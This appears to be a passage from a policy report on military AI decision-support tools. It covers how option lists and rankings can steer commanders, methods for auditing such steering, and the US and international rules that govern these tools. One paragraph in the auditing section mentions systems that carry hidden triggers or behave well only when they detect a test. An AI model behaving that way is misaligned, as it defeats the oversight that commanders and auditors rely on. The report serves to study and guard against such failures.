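French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, propose that AI should widen the set of options and leave the choice to people. The system would always offer several courses of action, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. They argue that presenting only one option makes the system an authority, and that seeing several could help a stressed commander who sees only two choices when others exist.

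French and Lindsay's case rests partly on a flight simulator study by Linda Skitka and colleagues. People with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to announce, while people without one noticed 97%. French and Lindsay also cite the USS Vincennes as a case of trusting a computer too much, but Kahn and colleagues interpret the incident the opposite way, so it is poor support for either side. French and Lindsay did not test their proposal, so their argument that people rely too much on automation is stronger than the evidence that extra options would fix the problem.

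A system that only generates options still controls what the commander sees, even if it never calls one "best." In the battalion example, the list of three plans that led the commander to the assault would satisfy the rule against single options. The system must also order the list and describe each plan, both of which can influence the choice, and it could add a weak plan to make another look better.

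The reminders that French and Lindsay suggest are not neutral either. One would tell troops that civilians are probably present, that the rules prohibit firing unless fired upon, and that nobody has fired. This choice of facts deliberately pushes troops toward restraint. French and Lindsay openly favour that push, and it may well be desirable.

Withholding recommendations can also make decisions less accurate. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people with AI advice were right more often overall than people without it. Commanders would lose that benefit wherever the system is more accurate than they are, as it may be when identifying aircraft. The case for withholding a recommendation is stronger for a whole course of action, because which one is best depends on weights that the commander should set.

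Some researchers would use AI to examine a person's own ideas instead. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that forcing designs still explain only the machine's decision, and proposes support built around the hypotheses a person is considering. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, suggest showing doctors what to consider rather than what to do. This approach would help a commander who already has a plausible plan more than one who hasn't thought of the right one. A system that generates options could be more useful to the second commander, so the two approaches could work together if the commander proposed ideas first.

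### Auditing with past cases

An audit can measure steering by rerunning past decisions with one feature changed. In the first stage, which needs only the software, testers enter the same case several times, changing the order of the facts or the wording of the request, and count how often the options or their ranking change. They should also repeat the unchanged request, because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

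Medical researchers have used this method, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. They wrote two versions of each of ten cases with the same clinical facts, but worded one version to trigger a particular bias. They ran both versions on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Those models are now well out of date, but the paired cases would work equally well on newer ones.

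Telling a model to avoid bias is not an adequate substitute for this kind of test. Redelmeier (2025) gave an OpenAI model medical questions with an added warning about cognitive biases. The model's answers became 50% longer and discussed biases more than 100 times as often, which could easily have led a reader to think the warning had worked, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%.

Testers can also check for missing options. Experienced planners, working without the system, list every feasible course of action for a past case, and the testers count how many of these the system produced. Testers should break down the results by type of plan, since a system that finds nine plans out of ten may still miss every plan that involves waiting.

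In the second stage, officers who did not work on the original cases each see one randomly chosen version and make a decision. In this invented audit, 400 officers see each version and choose between an air strike and artillery.

| Change between versions | Chose the air strike, version 1 | Chose the air strike, version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike listed first, then second | 53% | 50% | 3 points |
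| Air strike has "80% chance of success", then "20% chance of failure" | 54% | 49% | 5 points |
| Air strike recommended, then artillery recommended | 66% | 41% | 25 points |

With groups of this size, the margin of error for each difference is about 7 percentage points. Only the recommendation has a clear effect. The other two results are consistent with either no effect or a modest one. If each decision takes 15 minutes, one comparison uses 200 hours of officers' time.

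Even the 25-point difference doesn't prove that officers rely on the system too much, because following a reliable system is sensible. Testers need cases in which they know the recommendation is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which researchers gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors, and randomly assigned some of the physicians to a safeguard. A similar military trial could show whether a safeguard helps officers reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice.

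Audits need to be repeated because a software update can change how a system ranks options. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends regularly certifying units that use these systems and recording both software flaws and user mistakes. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that constraints work better when designers build them into the interface than when outsiders apply them in occasional reviews. She also wants officers' education to cover how AI systems frame options. Built-in constraints still need outside checks, because a designer who overlooked an option may build the same omission into the safeguard.

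An audit could miss tampering that relies on a hidden trigger. It could also miss a system that can tell a test from a real operation and behaves well only during tests. Mixing altered copies of recent, realistic cases into routine training would make tests harder, though not impossible, for the system to recognize.

### With only minutes to decide

The changes to the display all still work under a short deadline because they are made before the commander uses the system. Ranges take slightly longer to read than single numbers. A log is useful only if it is cut to a line or two, such as a description of the best rejected plan of a different kind.

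A headquarters cannot fit multiple advocacy and independent staff planning into a few minutes, but it can do both earlier. Before an operation, officers can argue about the weights and the types of option, and the red team can attack the scoring rule. CSET similarly recommends that commanders decide beforehand when and where to authorise a system, and prepare their forces to change its settings as the acceptable risk changes.

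The commander can still decide when to stop and question an assessment. Cohen and colleagues describe a "quick test" for this, which is met when there is time to think, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unfamiliar. Under this test, an officer who has seconds to deal with a familiar problem should act on what they recognize. Cohen and colleagues left the test out of their 90-minute course, so their experiment doesn't show whether it works.

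Recording an answer first is practical for simple judgments, such as identifying aircraft, as the West Point cadets did. A commander can't assess three courses of action in a few seconds, but could write down one preferred action and one number.

If an officer identifies an aircraft before seeing the system's answer, agreement between the two is evidence that the answer is right. Suppose the officer identifies 77% of aircraft correctly, the system identifies 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about 72 of every 100 aircraft, and about 97% of those shared answers will be correct. If the officer sees the system's answer first, agreement is much weaker evidence, because the officer may have copied it.

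A headquarters could require an officer to hold fire whenever the two answers differ and there is no time for a further check. This rule would apply to the other 28 aircraft in every 100. If friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common, the officer would let about 14 enemy aircraft pass among these 28.

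## What do current rules require of systems that present options?

The main rules and declarations on military AI do not specify which options a system must show or how it must rank and word them. Most call for human judgment over the use of force, which a commander can exercise even when choosing from a one-sided list of options. The best-known American rule may not cover decision-support systems.

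### The Pentagon's weapons directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept that phrase unchanged when it rewrote the directive that year, according to an annotated copy from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

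The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover software that recommends targets or gives commanders ranked courses of action. The directive's glossary makes this less clear. It counts a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to cue potential targets to an operator or to prioritise selected targets, as long as the operator still decides which ones to engage. Maven highlights possible targets and reportedly ranks them, so whether the directive covers it depends on whether it is part of a weapon system.

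The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that software passing targets to an aircraft is related equipment, but this would be much harder to argue for a tool that only drafts courses of action.

Even if the directive did cover Maven, its strictest requirement would not apply. Three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Developers would still have to test the system realistically, train its operators and obtain a legal review.

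The directive's clause on interfaces comes closest to regulating what a commander sees. In a hypothetical example, a screen lists three ways to strike a house and has a button to reject them all, but does not list another day of surveillance as an option.

| What the interface must do | What the invented screen does |
|---|---|
| Be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing what they do and what the system does | States that the operator picks a strike and the system sends the order |
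| Give transparent feedback on the system's status | Shows that every sensor and data link is working |
| Provide clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Has a labelled switch that operators have practised using |

The screen complies with the whole clause. It would still comply if it listed the most dangerous strike first or described each strike only by the lives it might save. A critic could cite the Pentagon's AI principles, repeated in the directive, which call for "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". But the directive does not specify whether a missing option counts as bias.

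Its definition of failure has a similar gap. Faulty human-machine interaction can cause failure, but the goal is to prevent unintended engagements, such as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. In the earlier example, the commander did intend to hit the supply truck that was ranked above a missile launcher. Because steering changes what the commander intends, the resulting strike would not normally count as unintended.

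### Rules for assessing and buying AI

In December 2025 Congress enacted the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law on military policy. Section 1533 covers decision support and requires the Pentagon to assess every "major" AI system, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). A system can qualify if it supports military operations or planning, has at least 500 users a year, and is tied to an information system that would cause serious harm if compromised. Maven, which has more than 50,000 users, very probably qualifies, but a planning tool used by 200 staff officers does not, even if many lives depend on it.

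The act gives a Pentagon team until 1 June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models, and the department until 1 January 2028 to use it to assess the major systems. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and ethical principles. Congress did not mention option lists, rankings or wording. But the team may add any other elements it considers appropriate, so it could include a test for missing options without a new law.

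Such a test would have to cover the software around the model as well as the model itself. In the earlier missile-launcher example, the weight *w* might be in ordinary code that sorts the model's output, and the length of the list might be in a settings file. A language model could pass every assessment while that software left the strike that endangered the fewest civilians off the list.

The act puts the chief digital and AI officer in charge of the team. Stanley, who held that post in 2026, has praised Maven's performance to Congress, so an assessment by outside testers would be more convincing.

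The nearest American rule on wording is in the contract templates for buying language models that the Pentagon issued in October 2026. They call for models that prioritise factual accuracy, acknowledge uncertainty and do not manipulate responses in favour of ideological positions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. These terms could help prevent a false casualty estimate or an unjustified "high confidence" label. They would not settle whether a briefing should say that 200 of 600 soldiers will live or that 400 will die, because both are accurate.

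The Pentagon's AI contract templates may not apply to targeting software. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that they implement a White House memo that exempts national security systems, but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. One provision of the memo could expose steering, because a company that builds a product on another firm's model may have to disclose the filters and system prompts (standing instructions) that it adds. An instruction to offer only strikes would probably be in a system prompt.

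### Proposals for fiscal 2027

Congress was still negotiating a compromise version of the fiscal 2027 authorisation act on 28 November 2026, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026). The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate never took up the one its armed services committee had approved, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not enact a final version.

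The Senate committee's draft would write the human-judgment standard and the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association reports that it would also require systems to record "target selection data and logic" and would create a repository of failures and near misses. The system records could help an investigator learn why the launcher ranked below the truck, but not why an option was never on the list.

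The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would extend the reviews from autonomous weapons to any "artificial intelligence capability", but, like the directive, it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. How much planning software it would cover depends on how the Pentagon reconciles those two provisions.

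The bill also sorts systems into two risk levels, and its criteria could understate the danger of decision support. A weapon belongs in the higher level if a failure would pose a moderate to high risk to human life or safety. An AI capability belongs there if it uses legally protected personal data or if a failure would severely affect its mission. A targeting tool that hid the safest strike but still destroyed its targets might therefore fall into the lower level.

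A separate House bill would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Independent information can greatly reduce a system's influence, as the radar operator example showed. But this rule would apply only to targets the system had proposed. The supply truck would pass verification because it really is an enemy supply truck, and nobody would have to look for the launcher.

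### International law and other governments

The law of armed conflict already requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. The commander in the missile-launcher example therefore has a legal duty to consider safer methods, but may not know about the one that the two-line screen left out.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, addresses the problem in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, where it comments on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC accepts that a well-designed system could help commanders comply with the law by analysing more information, but it urges caution about tools that recommend courses of action. Holland Michel warns that a system that merges many steps into one output may leave a person able only to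 approve or reject a plan.

The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge a system's output, check it against another source and have enough time to deliberate. In its view, relying only on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy a commander's legal duty to assess the available information. These recommendations would protect against steering better than a general call for human judgment would, especially if the other source could propose its own options. But they do not bind governments, and they do not specifically require a system to show the options it rejected.

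The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly covers decision-support systems. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. Under it, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. That training might make a commander more sceptical of the top option, but it would not show the commander which options the system had left out.

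Under the UN treaty on certain conventional weapons, a group of government experts has been negotiating possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2025 working text describes these as weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. That description does not cover software that lists targets for a person who then orders the strike, however selective the list is. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

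In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive that covers AI across defence, whether or not a system counts as a weapon. It applies five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks. One of those officers could ask why a planning tool never suggests waiting, but the principles do not require anyone to do so.

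### Should weapons rules cover decision support?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. They argue that errors in these systems can lead directly to the use of force even when a person is formally in control. They propose four requirements:

- The chain of command names one person who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force.
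- Operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting.
- The military keeps logs and readable records of the system's reasoning.
- Lawyers review the systems as a "means or method of warfare".

The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, the U.S. House bill on verifying targets, also requires the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising a use of force.

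Naming one person as responsible would make it harder for the analyst, the staff and the commander to blame each other, but that person would often be the commander, who is the one being steered. To address steering, a rule would also have to name whoever set the scoring rule and the length of the list. Legal review might also miss steering, since a lawyer might find all three rankings in the missile-launcher example lawful. Logs could do more to address it, if the reasons they record are the real ones.

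Delay is the most obvious objection. Even Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a summary of their own bill, warn that the United States could lose a decisive military advantage over China and Russia if it fails to field AI quickly. In October, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told officials to identify regulations that hinder technology adoption, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*.

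How much delay the change would cause depends on which parts of the directive the Pentagon extends. Sending every major software update to three senior officials could hold up a planning tool for months, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not ask for that. Their proposed review of every target would take time during operations. Suppose it involved three stages of ten minutes each. For the 2,000 targets struck in the first four days in Iran:

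2,000 × 30 minutes = 1,000 hours, or 250 hours a day

That would take 25 officers working ten-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could probably manage. But if a launcher will move in five minutes, a half-hour review would let it escape. The directive already allows waivers of senior review for urgent military need, and an extended version could include a similar exception for individual strikes. Commanders might then use the exception for most moving targets, where they have the least time to question a list.

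Another objection is that "decision support" is too broad a category. It could include a weather forecast or a fuel spreadsheet, and Maven itself handles budgeting as well as targeting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways partly avoid this problem by limiting their accountability rule to target generation and recommendations of lethal force. But this would exclude some tools that affect a commander's choice. In the example of the battalion running short of supplies, a logistics program that wrongly classed resupply as impossible could remove the commander's best option without recommending an attack.

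Opponents can also argue that new rules are unnecessary because commanders are already responsible for their decisions. The ICRC agrees that people cannot transfer legal responsibility to a machine. That responsibility gives commanders a strong reason to question the list of options, but it doesn't help them see what the software left out. If a commander chose the best of three lawful options, investigators might find no fault with the decision and never look into who removed a fourth option from the list.

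A narrower rule could avoid much of the delay. The Pentagon could require any tool that proposes using force to show at least one feasible alternative that doesn't use force, or state why it found none. This would add only a line or two to the screen. However, a developer could comply by adding an alternative no commander would choose, as staff officers have long done with throwaway courses of action.
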